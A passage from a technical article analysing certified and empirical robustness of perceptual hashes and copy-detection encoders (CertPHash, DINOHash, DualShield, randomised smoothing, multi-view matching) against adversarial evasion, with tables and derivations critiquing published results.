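The simplest calculation follows a range of values through the network. In the paper's toy example, an input lies between −1 and 2. A layer that doubles it gives −2 to 4, the ReLU turns this into 0 to 4, and two more layers that multiply by 3 and 4 give 0 to 48. The true output can't leave that range, but the range may be far too wide. Suppose two units always hold the same value, between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the calculation gives a range of −2 to 2. CertPHash also uses a method that takes more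 computation and bounds each unit by linear functions of the input, which lets such terms cancel.

The encoder, a network with 3 million weights for pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, learns to reproduce the hashes of an existing system. The training loss has three parts:

- The anti-evasion term is an upper bound on the distance between the target hash and the hash of the picture after the worst allowed change. The program also rotates, crops, recolours or compresses many of the pictures first.
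- The anti-collision term calculates how close the hashes of two different pictures could come under the worst changes, and adds a penalty if that is below the match threshold.
- A third term keeps the calculated ranges narrow while the program raises the training budget from zero to its target, and then fades out.

Once an encoder is trained, the verifier checks how far each picture's hash can move under any change within the budget. If the largest possible movement stays within the match threshold, no such change can evade the detector. The table gives the share of 10,000 photographs for which the verifier proved this, for encoders that imitate Microsoft's PhotoDNA at its usual threshold of 1,800. Each budget is the most that any pixel value may change (the ℓ∞ distance), in grey levels.

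| Training | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97.4% | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, up to 8 levels | 99.96% | 97.4% | 40.7% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash, up to 1 level | 100% | 100% | 93.9% | 79.5% |
| CertPHash, up to 8 levels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A guarantee of 8 grey levels on every value is far larger than the other certificates so far, and it adds no computation when the detector runs. Training took about five times as long as ordinary training, slightly less time than adversarial training. For changes measured in ℓ2, the certificates reach a norm of 0.2, or 0.46 grey levels at this picture size.

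The 0.01% figure might understate how safe the adversarially trained encoder is, so Yang, Liu and colleagues also attacked the encoders, using changes with an ℓ2 norm of about 3.7. The attacks succeeded on 89.2% of the pictures against the ordinary encoder, 68.8% against the adversarially trained one and 1.0% against CertPHash.

The attack they present as a test beyond the certified budget exceeds that budget only slightly. A norm of 3.7 on these pictures is 8.5 grey levels per value, and the largest change to any value in a picture averaged 8.9, so the attack moved nearly every value by about the same amount, just over the 8 levels the proof covers. At larger budgets, from 11.5 to 52 grey levels, Sun and colleagues evaded the PhotoDNA version for 94% of their pairs on average.

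### Does CertPHash still tell pictures apart?

The certified rates mean little without the rate of false matches. For this, the team mainly reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a genuine copy scores as more similar than an unrelated picture. Over 16 everyday transformations, the version of CertPHash trained with a budget of one grey level, rather than eight, averages 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash. On a test with explicit pictures, the two versions scored almost the same, 0.914 and 0.911.

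These are good results, but the measure is too coarse for a detector with a large database. A score of 0.98 could mean one false match in a hundred comparisons or one in a billion. The paper plots false-positive rates near zero for most settings, but at whichever threshold suits the encoder best, while the certified rates use PhotoDNA's threshold. The same detector may therefore not achieve both results. The retest by Sun and colleagues suggests that it doesn't, since the PhotoDNA version matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, a database of 100 unrelated references would flag almost every innocent picture.

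When the team removed the anti-collision term, false positives became frequent. This is the clearest direct evidence that training an encoder only to keep embeddings stable when inputs change pushes the embeddings of unrelated items together.

Yang, Liu and colleagues also tried to prove that no picture can match two different references. Their verifier starts from all the hashes that would match a reference and calculates a region containing every picture that could produce them. If two references' regions don't overlap, no picture matches both. The proof succeeded in 95.4% of cases at PDQ's usual threshold, but only for handwritten digits and a four-layer network, because the method can't handle larger networks. The search also covered only pictures within 96 grey levels of each original. The paper's headline pairs this 95% with the 100% rate for evasion, and a reader could easily take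 both for results on photographs.

### DINOHash

A larger encoder trained on far more varied pictures might have more capacity to filter out an attacker's patterns. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) uses DINOv2, Meta's general-purpose image encoder, to recognise AI-generated pictures after people have edited and shared them. Its method, DINOHash, reduces DINOv2's 768 numbers to 96 uncorrelated ones and keeps only their signs, giving a 96-bit hash. The team then trained the encoder on attacked images.

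They claim that this training alone makes evasion extremely difficult even for an attacker who has the weights. That is far too strong, because Sun and colleagues' white-box attacks evaded DINOHash every time at the budgets they used. The training may still help against fainter changes, since the smallest of those budgets, 11.5 grey levels, is above the 8 levels that Singhi and colleagues give as the typical upper limit for an attack.

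DINOHash clearly outperformed NeuralHash in tests with everyday edits. Each image was cropped by 20% on every side and heavily compressed as a JPEG, then a filter was applied, a square was erased and a line of random text was added. On average across the tests, the share of hash bits that stayed the same was 12% higher with DINOHash than with the best earlier methods.

The false-match rate behind these comparisons is calculated rather than measured. The calculation assumes that unrelated pictures agree on each bit with probability one half, independently of the other bits, so the number of matching bits follows a binomial distribution. When up to 19 of the 96 bits may differ, this gives about one false match in a billion comparisons. But making numbers uncorrelated does not make them independent, and for PDQ the same kind of model was wrong by a factor of ten thousand at a strict threshold.

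### Limiting what one edit can do to a text

For text, adversarial training follows the same two steps, except that the attack tries different misspellings or word replacements and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. Training then adjusts the encoder so that this edit moves the embedding less. The certificate also carries over, with the size of the change measured in edits instead of by a norm. If no single edit can move the embedding by more than L, and the embedding has to move a distance D to leave the match region, evasion takes at least D/L edits.

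A simple encoder with such a limit slides a five-character window along the text, turns each window into a vector of length at most one, and adds up the vectors. Replacing a character changes at most five windows, and each of their vectors moves by at most 2, so the sum moves by at most 10. Inserting a character replaces the four windows that spanned the insertion point with five new ones, so the sum moves by at most 9. Deleting a character does the reverse. The other windows only change position, which doesn't affect the sum.

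If a text has 1,000 windows whose sum has length 700, and its similarity starts at 0.95 against a threshold of 0.80, the sum has to move by 700 × sin 18.7°, or 224, to cross the threshold. An attacker therefore needs at least 23 character edits, whatever the edits are.

The drawback is that the encoder processes only five characters at a time. It captures spelling rather than meaning, so a faithful paraphrase, which replaces nearly all the five-character windows, evades it easily. A transformer can match paraphrases because it mixes information between words, but this mixing also rules out such a simple limit on how far one edit can move the embedding.

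## Randomised smoothing and the budgets it can guarantee

Randomised smoothing limits how much a small change to the query can affect a detector's output. It doesn't depend on the encoder's internals, so it works for any network, including transformers. The detector makes many copies of the query, adds fresh random noise to each, runs them all through the encoder and combines the results by a vote or an average. A small change to the query leaves the distribution of noisy copies mostly the same, so the combined result can't change much. The method needs no retraining, but the changes it provably withstands are very small.

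### Taking a vote

In the voting version, the program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image, applies the ordinary matching rule to each noisy copy and goes with the majority. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy matches. If p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can turn the majority against a match, where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.975, R is 0.196.

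The formula comes from the worst case, a detector with a flat boundary between match and no match. This is the easiest to evade of all the detectors that match 97.5% of the noisy copies. In the direction perpendicular to the boundary, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Since 2.5% of the curve lies beyond the boundary, the query must be 1.96σ away from it. A change of that size can move the query onto the boundary, where the votes split evenly. If the boundary has any other shape, it takes a larger change to split the votes evenly.

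*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that this worst case can occur, so no proof can guarantee a larger radius from p alone. A real encoder's boundary is probably much less favourable to the attacker, but showing that requires more information about the encoder.

### Averaging the embeddings

The other version replaces the embedding of the query with the mean embedding of its noisy copies. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, prove that if the original embeddings have length one, the Lipschitz constant of the mean is at most

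L = √(2/(πσ²)) ≈ 0.80/σ

In the proof, the rate at which the mean embedding changes equals the average of embedding times noise, divided by σ². When the query moves in one direction, only the noise along that direction matters. Its average absolute size is σ√(2/π), and dividing by σ² gives L, which does not depend on the number of pixels or embedding dimensions. For σ = 0.1, L is about 8, whereas multiplying the constants of 50 layers could give 10¹⁵.

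RetrievalGuard, the image-search defence by Wu and colleagues, uses a slightly sharper bound. Let d again be the distance from the query to the nearest wrong item minus the distance to the nearest right one, now measured between mean embeddings. For embeddings of length one, a wrong item can't become the nearest unless the change has a norm of at least

r = 2σΦ⁻¹(½ + d/8)

Two embeddings of length at most one are never more than 2 apart, so d is at most 2 and the radius r is at most 1.35σ, however much computation is used.

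The program can only estimate the mean, so it subtracts a safety allowance from d. With 128-dimensional embeddings and a 1% chance of error, the paper's formula gives an allowance of 0.068 for 100,000 noisy copies and 0.215 for 10,000. If the allowance uses up the whole margin, the program gives no guarantee. In the paper's tests with σ = 1, this happened for about 4% of correctly retrieved pictures when the program used 100,000 copies and 14% when it used 10,000.

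Wu and colleagues tested RetrievalGuard on 120,053 product photographs, using 1,000 products that the encoder had not seen in training. They tried σ from 0.1 to 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise at the largest setting heavily obscures the picture. More noise allowed larger radii but made the search less accurate, and training the encoder on noisy pictures improved results at every setting. The paper plots the share of pictures certified at each radius but doesn't give the numbers. Even at σ = 1, the ceiling on the certified radius is only 0.89 grey levels for a 224 × 224-pixel picture.

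Pautov and colleagues studied few-shot learning, in which a program learns a new category from one or a few examples. The program averages the examples' embeddings into a prototype and assigns a new picture to the nearest prototype. Their guaranteed radius is the distance from the mean embedding to the boundary between the two nearest prototypes, divided by L. They tested 500 pictures from each of three collections. They could give no guarantee for 1.2% to 3.8% of the pictures, because even 500,000 noisy copies were not enough to determine which prototype was nearest.

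The paper's formula for the distance to the boundary mistakenly divides by twice the squared distance between the two prototypes. By plane geometry, it should divide by twice the unsquared distance. If the prototypes are less than 1 apart, the error overstates the distance to the boundary. The pseudocode uses the same expression, so some of the plotted radii may be too large.

### A radius for a fixed similarity threshold

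Neither paper covers a detector that compares a similarity with a fixed threshold, but a radius for such a detector follows from a standard lemma that Levine and colleagues state. For any function with values between 0 and 1, averaging over Gaussian noise and then applying Φ⁻¹ to the average gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

A cosine runs from −1 to 1, so (1 + cosine)/2 runs from 0 to 1. Let s be the mean similarity between the reference and the noisy copies of the query, and let the detector declare a match if s is at least τ. A change of norm ‖δ‖ can lower Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Evasion is therefore impossible for changes smaller than

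R = σ[Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − Φ⁻¹((1 + τ)/2)]

This formula follows from the lemma but does not appear in any of these papers. For s = 0.95, τ = 0.80 and σ = 0.1, it gives 0.1 × (1.960 − 1.282), or about 0.068. The simpler calculation, dividing the drop of 0.15 by L, gives only 0.019.

Here s is the mean of the similarities, not the similarity of the mean embedding after the program rescales it to length one. The mean of the similarities is easier to estimate because it is an ordinary average of numbers between −1 and 1. Even so, with 5,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, a standard allowance for sampling error (Hoeffding's inequality) cuts the radius from 0.068 to 0.035. With 100,000 copies, the radius is 0.059.

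If every noisy copy scores close to 0.95, all 5,000 copies pass the threshold of 0.80, and voting guarantees a radius of 0.299, much larger than the radius from averaging. The guarantee from averaging is smaller because it must also hold for a detector that gives 97.5% of the copies a similarity of 1 and the rest −1, which produces the same mean of 0.95.

### DualShield

DualShield, the defence by Sun and colleagues, combines voting with hardening, a change to the reference image before publication. The hardening program searches for 200 steps and may change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels. It looks for a change that makes noisy and attacked copies match the reference more reliably, with penalties for matching unrelated images and for visible damage. The platform publishes the altered image and stores it as the reference. When someone uploads a query, the program adds noise with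 σ = 0.1 to both the query and the reference, compares them, and repeats this with new noise.

The team tested eight hashes on 300 pairs each, drawn equally from three collections, two of photographs and one of AI-generated pictures. The white-box attacker knew the hash, the threshold and the defence, and had 300 gradient steps and three random starting points. Averaged over the hashes and the three budgets, the attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time without a defence, 43.8% with smoothing alone and 11.8% with smoothing and hardening. Each table cell gives the success rate with smoothing alone, then with smoothing and hardening.

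| Hash | ℓ2 norm up to 40 | Up to 90 | Up to 180 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuralHash | 43.7% → 0% | 76.0% → 1.7% | 94.3% → 60.0% |
| DINOHash | 23.3% → 0% | 54.7% → 2.7% | 81.3% → 39.3% |
| HybridHash | 3.3% → 0% | 21.7% → 0% | 40.7% → 3.0% |
| SSCD | 56.0% → 0% | 85.0% → 0% | 98.7% → 10.0% |
| SimDINO | 64.7% → 0.7% | 86.7% → 32.0% | 99.3% → 98.3% |
| ViT2Hash | 13.0% → 0% | 37.0% → 0.3% | 72.0% → 35.7% |
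| C-PDNA | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| C-PDQ | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Average | 25.5% → 0.1% | 45.1% → 4.6% | 60.8% → 30.8% |

C-PDNA and C-PDQ are the CertPHash encoders that imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ. C-PDQ's zeros are uninformative because it matches every pair. Excluding C-PDQ raises the overall averages to 50.1% for smoothing alone and 13.5% for both.

The black-box attacker could submit 1,500 queries and saw the number of differing bits after each one. On average, his attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time without a defence, 18.0% with smoothing and 1.3% with both smoothing and hardening. With both defences, every attack failed at the two smaller budgets. At the largest budget, attacks succeeded on 13.3% of the pairs for NeuralHash, 17.7% for SSCD and none for the other hashes. Smoothing alone hardly helped, so nearly all of the protection came from adding hardening. Sun and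 colleagues say that neither part explains the whole gain, but they did not test hardening without smoothing.

Hardening also depends on the attacker having only the altered picture. If a platform first learns of an intimate photograph when the victim reports it, the platform can't alter the copies already in circulation, so the 43.8% for smoothing alone is the more relevant figure. To protect future references this way, a platform would have to alter every upload in advance, since it doesn't know which ones it will later ban.

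The alteration is also sometimes visible. If every value changed by the full 16 levels, the change would have a norm of 56, more than the attacker's smallest budget. The hardened images' average SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures, ranged from about 0.63 for ViT2Hash to 0.99 for C-PDQ. The paper calls the alteration imperceptible but acknowledges visible differences in texture for DINOHash and HybridHash.

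### Copies that the defended hashes miss

With the full defence, SSCD, a network designed for detecting copies, missed 23.6% of ordinary transformed copies, up from 0.5%. That average covers seven transformations, including several that caused no misses. The losses were mainly in cropping and rotation:

| SSCD, mildest setting | No defence | Smoothing | Smoothing and hardening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
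| Crop to 90% of each side | 2.0% | 35.0% | 79.3% |
| Rotation by 2° | 1.3% | 31.7% | 69.0% |
| Blur | 0% | 0.8% | 17.2% |

The guarantee doesn't cover cropping, because the change a crop makes has a very large ℓ2 norm. Trimming the edges of a picture in a photo editor evades the defended SSCD about four times in five, whereas the white-box attack, with full knowledge of the system and a budget of 52 grey levels, succeeded only one time in ten. The defence also raised the share of slightly cropped copies that NeuralHash and SimDINO missed from almost none to 26.7% and 22.9%, respectively.

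The defence hardly affected false matches. Four hashes had none among 2,000 unrelated pairs, with or without the defence. HybridHash rose from 0.05% to 0.30%, and C-PDNA stayed near 6%. But a hash with a true false-match rate of about one in 700 could still produce none in 2,000 comparisons, and that rate would be far too high for a database of a million references.

### Why almost every radius is 0.2993

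Sun and colleagues report a mean certified radius of 0.2993 for seven of the eight hashes and 0.2987 for NeuralHash. The values are so close, even though the encoders are very different, because of the experiment's settings.

The program uses 5,000 noisy pairs to estimate p and accepts a 0.1% chance of overestimating it. Even if all 5,000 match, p might be slightly below 1. The smallest p that would still produce 5,000 matches with a probability of at least 0.001 is 0.001^(1/5000), or 0.99862. The largest radius the program can report is therefore

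0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.99862) = 0.2993

A single miss among the 5,000 would lower that pair's radius to 0.290. A mean of 0.2993 allows only about two misses in the 1.5 million comparisons for each hash. The votes were therefore practically unanimous, but the radius doesn't measure how far the picture was from the boundary. C-PDQ, which matches everything, has the same radius as the best of the other hashes. So does SimDINO, although attacks with a norm of 90 evaded it 32% of the time.

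With smoothing alone, the votes were less unanimous and the radii varied between hashes. The average radius was 0.277 for HybridHash, for example, and 0.169 for NeuralHash. Only 63.7% of NeuralHash's pairs could be certified for a radius of 0.1. With hardening, all of these pairs could be certified for a radius of at least 0.2.

Taking more samples raises the ceiling very slowly:

| Noisy copies, all matching | Largest radius for σ = 0.1 | In grey levels, 512 × 512 pixels |
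| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.150 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.246 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.299 | 0.09 |
| 50,000 | 0.364 | 0.10 |
| 500,000 | 0.419 | 0.12 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.469 | 0.13 |

The guaranteed budget grows in direct proportion to the noise level σ, provided the noisy copies still match. A guarantee against changes of norm 40 with 5,000 samples would require a σ of 13.4, which is more than 13 times the range from black to white and would destroy any picture.

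### Between 0.3 and 40

The smallest attack budget in the experiment, a norm of 40 (about 11.5 grey levels), is 134 times the certified radius. Between those two sizes, there is no proof that changes fail and no systematic search for the smallest one that works. The attack with a cap of 40 could also make smaller changes, but with both defences in place it succeeded on only two of SimDINO's 300 pairs and on none for the other hashes. The smallest change that works on those two pairs is therefore between 0.3 and 40, while for the rest the experiment shows only that one kind of attack failed.

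How much we can conclude from that failure depends on how strong the attack was. The protocol doesn't specify whether the attacker averaged his gradients over the defence's noise, although the hardening program does this for its own optimisation. Without averaging, the attacker follows the gradient of a single noisy comparison, or of one without noise, while the defence decides by a vote over many noisy comparisons. Sun and colleagues warn that current attacks may fall well short of the true worst case and that stronger ones may follow.

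The sizes of the attacks' changes don't show the smallest change needed either. They averaged 39.3, 89.7 and 179.2, just under the three caps, even against undefended hashes that a much smaller change would probably evade. At a cap of 180, the attacked pictures had the same average SSIM, 0.171, for all eight undefended hashes, which would be unlikely if each attack had built its own pattern. Most of each change was probably the random noise that the attack started from, and the attack probably stopped after a few directed steps because they were enough.

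The noise the defence adds has a norm of about 89 on these images, nearly 300 times the certified radius. A detector can therefore recognise almost every copy that has moved by 89 in a random direction, even though the proof can't rule out that a directed change of 0.3 evades it. Fawzi and colleagues found the same kind of gap between random and directed changes, a factor of about √n, for nearly flat boundaries. The gap here is about a third of that because the boundary is about three standard deviations of the noise away, judging by the votes.

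### What the guarantee costs

Smoothing has two drawbacks, according to Brau and colleagues. It takes a lot of computation, and its guarantee holds only with a certain probability. DualShield uses 100 noisy pairs to decide whether there is a match and another 5,000 to compute the radius. Each pair needs two runs of the encoder, so one comparison takes 10,200 runs. On an older graphics card, Wu and colleagues needed about three minutes for 100,000 runs of ResNet50, a standard network. At that rate, 5,000 runs would take about nine seconds. Pautov and colleagues used a much smaller network and needed 4.7 seconds per picture with 100,000 samples.

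A platform can avoid most of this work. The guarantee doesn't require adding noise to the reference, since only the query can change. The platform could also compute the radius once for an exact copy of each reference and take only the 100 votes when a query arrives. This slightly reduces the guarantee, because the computed radius applies to the majority over all possible noise. At the edge of that radius the majority is almost an even split, so a sample of 100 votes could give the wrong result. For 100 votes to be right 99.9% of the time, about 65% of the noisy copies must still match, which reduces the radius from 0.299 to about 0.26.

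A platform searching a large database might first use the ordinary hash to shortlist likely references and then take votes only on those. But the guarantee doesn't cover the shortlisting, and a small change that keeps the right reference off the shortlist evades the whole system. To keep the guarantee, the platform has to compare the noisy copies with every reference.

The accepted 0.1% chance of error applies to each pair separately, so across a million references, up to 1,000 of the certified radii could be too large.

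LipSim guarantees a radius of 0.64 for an exact copy at a threshold of 0.80, about twice DualShield's radius. The guarantee takes one run of the encoder and has no chance of error. But LipSim requires training a new network, which is less accurate on unaltered pictures. Smoothing's main advantage is that it works with an encoder a platform already has.

### Larger pictures

The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) doesn't contain the number of pixels, so the same ℓ2 radius allows a smaller change per value on a larger picture. A radius of 0.2993 is 0.69 grey levels at 64 × 64 pixels, 0.20 at 224 × 224 and 0.09 at 512 × 512. Guaranteeing that no attacker can evade detection by changing every value of the largest picture by 8 levels would take an ℓ2 radius of 27.8, which requires σ = 9.3 with unanimous votes from 5,000 samples. Wu and colleagues cite several theoretical papers that find a "curse of dimensionality"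 in randomised smoothing, including one on ℓ∞ guarantees like this one.

Larger pictures can sometimes tolerate more noise, which partly makes up for this. If each pixel becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, averaging over each block reduces the noise by a factor of b. A suitable encoder could then withstand b times as much noise and give b times the ℓ2 radius, so the guarantee per value would stay the same. But photographs contain fine detail that this averaging removes, and an existing hash may not average the blocks.

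### Tighter proofs

The radius can grow if the proof uses more information than p. Levine and colleagues added the gradient of the vote, which shows how fast p changes as the query moves. The worst case given p alone is a flat boundary, which implies a steep gradient, so a gradient near zero rules it out. The next-worst case has two flat boundaries, one on either side of the query, and the attacker needs to reach only one of them. For DualShield's nearly unanimous votes, even a gradient of exactly zero would raise the radius only from 0.299 to about 0.32. Levine's method is also impractical for large images, because the number of samples it needs to estimate the gradient's length grows in proportion to the number of pixel values.

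*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) proposes two improvements. The first is a better way to divide the allowed chance of error among a classifier's classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this method typically leaves only three to five groups to consider. It doesn't help a detector, because a detector has only two outcomes, match and no match.

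The second improvement uses the Lipschitz constant of the network before smoothing, which limits how quickly its output can change. The guarantee for an ordinary vote has to cover the worst case, a detector that switches abruptly from match to no match. The Lipschitz constant rules out such a switch, so the guaranteed radius grows. The gain shrinks as p approaches 1 or the noise gets stronger, so it would be small for DualShield's pairs, whose votes are nearly unanimous. The method also needs a gradual score, which a yes-or-no vote on each copy doesn't provide.

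For the network ResNet-110, multiplying the layers' constants gives bounds between about 10 billion and 3 trillion, which are too large to be useful. Delattre and colleagues therefore searched for the steepest response near each picture. The search can miss a steeper one, and they describe the resulting radii as approximations rather than guarantees. Their estimates came closer to the size of changes that the network withstood under attack. They say their attack was probably too weak, because it did not target the smoothed classifier directly.

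They also found that training on noisy pictures makes a network much less sensitive to small changes in its input. The steepest response they measured for ResNet-110 was 235 after ordinary training, 27 after training with noise of σ = 0.12 and 3.8 with σ = 1. If encoders for copy detection behave similarly, attackers would probably need larger changes in practice after noise training, even where the provable radius is already at its maximum.

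### Deleting words at random

Gaussian noise makes no sense for text, but randomly deleting words has a similar effect. The program makes many copies of the query, deletes each word in each copy independently with probability q, runs the ordinary detector on what is left of each, and takes a vote of the results.

Suppose an attacker replaces k words. With probability qᵏ, the program deletes all k of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. The vote can therefore differ only in the other cases, and the share of copies that match falls by at most 1 − qᵏ. The majority still finds a match as long as

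p − (1 − qᵏ) > ½

If all 5,000 copies match, p is at least 0.9986, with the same small chance of error as before. The attacker must then replace at least seven words to evade detection if the program deletes 90% of the words, and at least 14 if it deletes 95%. If it deletes only 50%, it can't guarantee detection after even one replacement, because the replaced word survives in half of the copies.

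The bound depends on the kind of edit. When the program deletes 90% of the words, the bound covers up to 55 deleted words but only six inserted ones. It is larger for deletions because an attacker who deletes words produces a text that the program's own deletions could have produced, and nearly all of those texts already match. Inserted words add material that the detector has never voted on.

Taking more samples hardly increases the number of replacements that can be guaranteed. Even if p were exactly 1, qᵏ would have to stay above one half, which allows only six replacements at 90% deletion. To guarantee more, the program has to delete more words, and the detector has to recognise the text from those that remain. In a text of 1,000 words, 90% deletion leaves about 100 scattered words and 95% leaves 50, roughly the length that BM25 needed to find paraphrases reliably. An encoder trained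 on whole sentences would probably do worse on such fragments than a method that only counts shared words.

The guarantee holds for any detector, including a transformer in which one replacement changes every token's vector. But a guarantee against 13 replacements in 1,000 words covers changes to only 1.3% of the text, and a paraphrasing program such as DIPPER changes about 60%.

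## Comparing several views of the same input

Randomised smoothing runs thousands of noisy copies of one query through the encoder. A detector can instead use a few versions of the query that differ in a planned way, and compare each with the reference separately. Each version is called a view, and the defender hopes a change that evades detection in one view will be caught in another.

For a picture, the views can be crops or copies with one part hidden by a grey rectangle. For a document, they can be separate passages or copies with some words masked. A detector can also run several encoders on the same input and treat each result as a view. It can use all its views every time, or choose among them at random and keep the choice secret. Four views take four encoder runs, while DualShield needs 10,200 for one comparison with a computed radius.

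### Any, most or average

The detector can declare a match if any view matches, if most views match, or if the average similarity reaches the threshold. The straight-line approximation used earlier shows how much harder each rule is to evade. (The derivation is the author's own, not a published result.)

Suppose there are k views, and each has a similarity that exceeds the threshold by a margin m. The gradient of each similarity has length G, and the cosine between any two gradients is c. To evade the any-match rule, the attacker has to lower every view's similarity by m, and therefore their sum by km. The sum falls fastest against the sum of the gradients, which has length

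G√(k(1 + (k − 1)c))

Dividing km by this length gives the smallest change that could work:

‖δ‖ ≈ (m/G) · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

A step of this size does work, because it lowers all k similarities equally and takes every view to the threshold at once.

The budget for a single view is m/G. With four views, the attacker needs twice that if the gradients are unrelated (c = 0), about 1.26 times that if c = 0.5, and the same budget if all four gradients point the same way (c = 1). Adding more views has diminishing returns, and the budget can grow by at most a factor of 1/√c, which is 1.41 for c = 0.5.

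The table compares the rules for four views. The last column gives the whole detector's false-match rate at the same threshold, where p is the probability that a single view wrongly matches an unrelated item.

| Rule | Budget, c = 0 | Budget, c = 0.5 | False matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One view | 1 | 1 | p |
| Any of four matches | 2 | 1.26 | up to 4p |
| At least three of four match | 1.41 | 1.15 | up to 1.33p |
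| The average reaches the threshold | 2 | 1.26 | usually below p |

Under the three-of-four rule, an attacker has to defeat only two views, so a smaller change is enough. The number of false matches can be far below 1.33p if the views err independently. Averaging looks best in the table because evading it takes as large a change as evading the any-match rule, and the views' chance errors partly cancel.

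Averaging loses this advantage when one view is much more sensitive than the others. Suppose two views have equal margins m and unrelated gradients, one ten times as long as the other. Under the average rule, the attacker can evade detection by lowering the sensitive view's similarity by almost 2m while barely changing the other's. Under the any-match rule, the attacker must also lower the stable view's similarity by m, which takes a change about five times as large.

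*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes a copy detector for AI-generated images that combines visual, CLIP and texture features with weights of 0.24, 0.38 and 0.38. It declares a copy if the combined similarity reaches 0.938. If the combined value is a weighted average of three similarities, an exact copy escapes detection when its texture similarity drops from 1 to 0.83, even if the other two don't change. The paper's examples show that matches survive noise, blur, flips, a 20% centre crop and a 30° rotation, but these are all ordinary distortions, and none was designed to target the weakest of the three features.

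### What a stricter threshold takes back

Under the any-match rule, four views can produce up to four times as many false matches, and the defender may have to raise the threshold to compensate. In the earlier example of crowded embeddings, unrelated items had an average similarity of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a threshold of about 0.825 gave three false matches in a million. Raising the threshold by about 0.014 would cut that rate to a quarter.

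This loss is small for a query with a similarity of 0.95. The margin shrinks from 0.125 to 0.111, and the gain from using four views falls from 2 to 1.77 if their gradients are unrelated, or from 1.26 to 1.12 if c = 0.5. But a query at 0.85 starts with a margin of only 0.025 and loses more than half of it. Even with unrelated gradients, the attacker then needs only 0.86 times the single-view change, so the four views make evasion easier for heavily edited copies.

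Averaging can help the defender. If the four views' errors on unrelated items were independent, averaging would halve their standard deviation, and the defender could lower the threshold to 0.71. Crops of one picture share most of their content, so the real reduction would be much smaller.

### Changes confined to one part

The formula assumes that a change affects every view. The any-match rule does much better when some views don't contain the change at all.

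Suppose an attacker adds patterned glasses or a sticker to a face, and the altered area fits inside a 28 × 28 pixel square on a 112 × 112 crop. Nine 56 × 56 masks, placed 28 pixels apart, are enough to ensure that at least one covers the whole square, wherever it is. The encoder's result for that masked copy can't depend on the attacker's pattern. If all nine masked copies of the unaltered photograph match, at least one masked copy of the altered photograph must match too, so no pattern of that size can succeed. This proof doesn't depend on the norm of the change or on any assumption about the encoder.

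The guarantee has drawbacks, because each mask hides a quarter of the face and the nine views can produce up to nine times as many false matches. It also fails if the attacker alters two distant areas. If the attacker adds faint noise to the whole picture, every masked copy still contains most of the change, and the correlation between the gradients again limits the gain.

Splitting a document into passages serves the same purpose as masking parts of a picture. Appended text can dilute the embedding of a whole document. With the averaging encoder and a threshold of 0.80, filler 75% as long as the original was enough to evade detection. If the detector compares passages instead, the original passages still score 1, however much text the attacker appends. This requires the any-match rule, because averaging the passage scores would let the filler lower the result again.

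The passages also need to overlap. Inserting text at the start shifts every passage boundary, so a window of the new document may contain only half of a stored passage, plus other text. With the same averaging encoder, that window's similarity can fall to 0.71, below a threshold of 0.80. If the windows overlap by half, at least one contains three-quarters of the stored passage, and its similarity is about 0.95.

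An attacker can still evade passage scoring by spreading filler through the text. This again takes about 75% as much filler as original text, but every passage must now contain its share, which harms readability far more than adding an appendix. Paraphrasing each passage also still works. Very short passages are a poor choice for scoring, since even BM25 performed poorly on them.

Comparing passages instead of whole documents creates more chances for false matches. A document of 1,000 words has 19 windows of 100 words that overlap by half, and a reference of the same length has ten separate passages, so one comparison becomes 190. To keep the false-match rate in the example above, the threshold would have to rise by about 0.05, or one standard deviation. Standard legal notices and quotations cause matches that no threshold can remove, because the passages are identical.

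### When the attacker averages over random views

If the detector chooses a view at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random views, as they would against random resizing. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method as Expectation Over Transformation. The attack samples new transformations at every step, and the final image also works under most transformations that were never sampled.

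"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested an attack that alters a picture so that a classifier gives it one chosen wrong label, even after random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. The test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Over 1,000 new random transformations of each altered picture, the classifier gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time on average and the right one 0.9% of the time. The paper also tested a 3D-printed plastic turtle with an altered surface pattern, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different angles.

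The attacker needs a larger change to do this. Athalye and colleagues observe that a wider range of transformations generally needs a larger perturbation, and the earlier derivation gives an estimate of how much larger. With a great many possible views, the average gradient has length G√c, so the attacker needs a change of (m/G)/√c. If the cosine c between the gradients is 0.9, the random choice increases the required change by only 5%. If c is 0.25, the required change doubles. Randomness therefore helps the defender only where different pixel changes matter in different views. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) provides some experimental support for this, finding that the more a randomised defence's gradients varied between draws, the better the defence worked.

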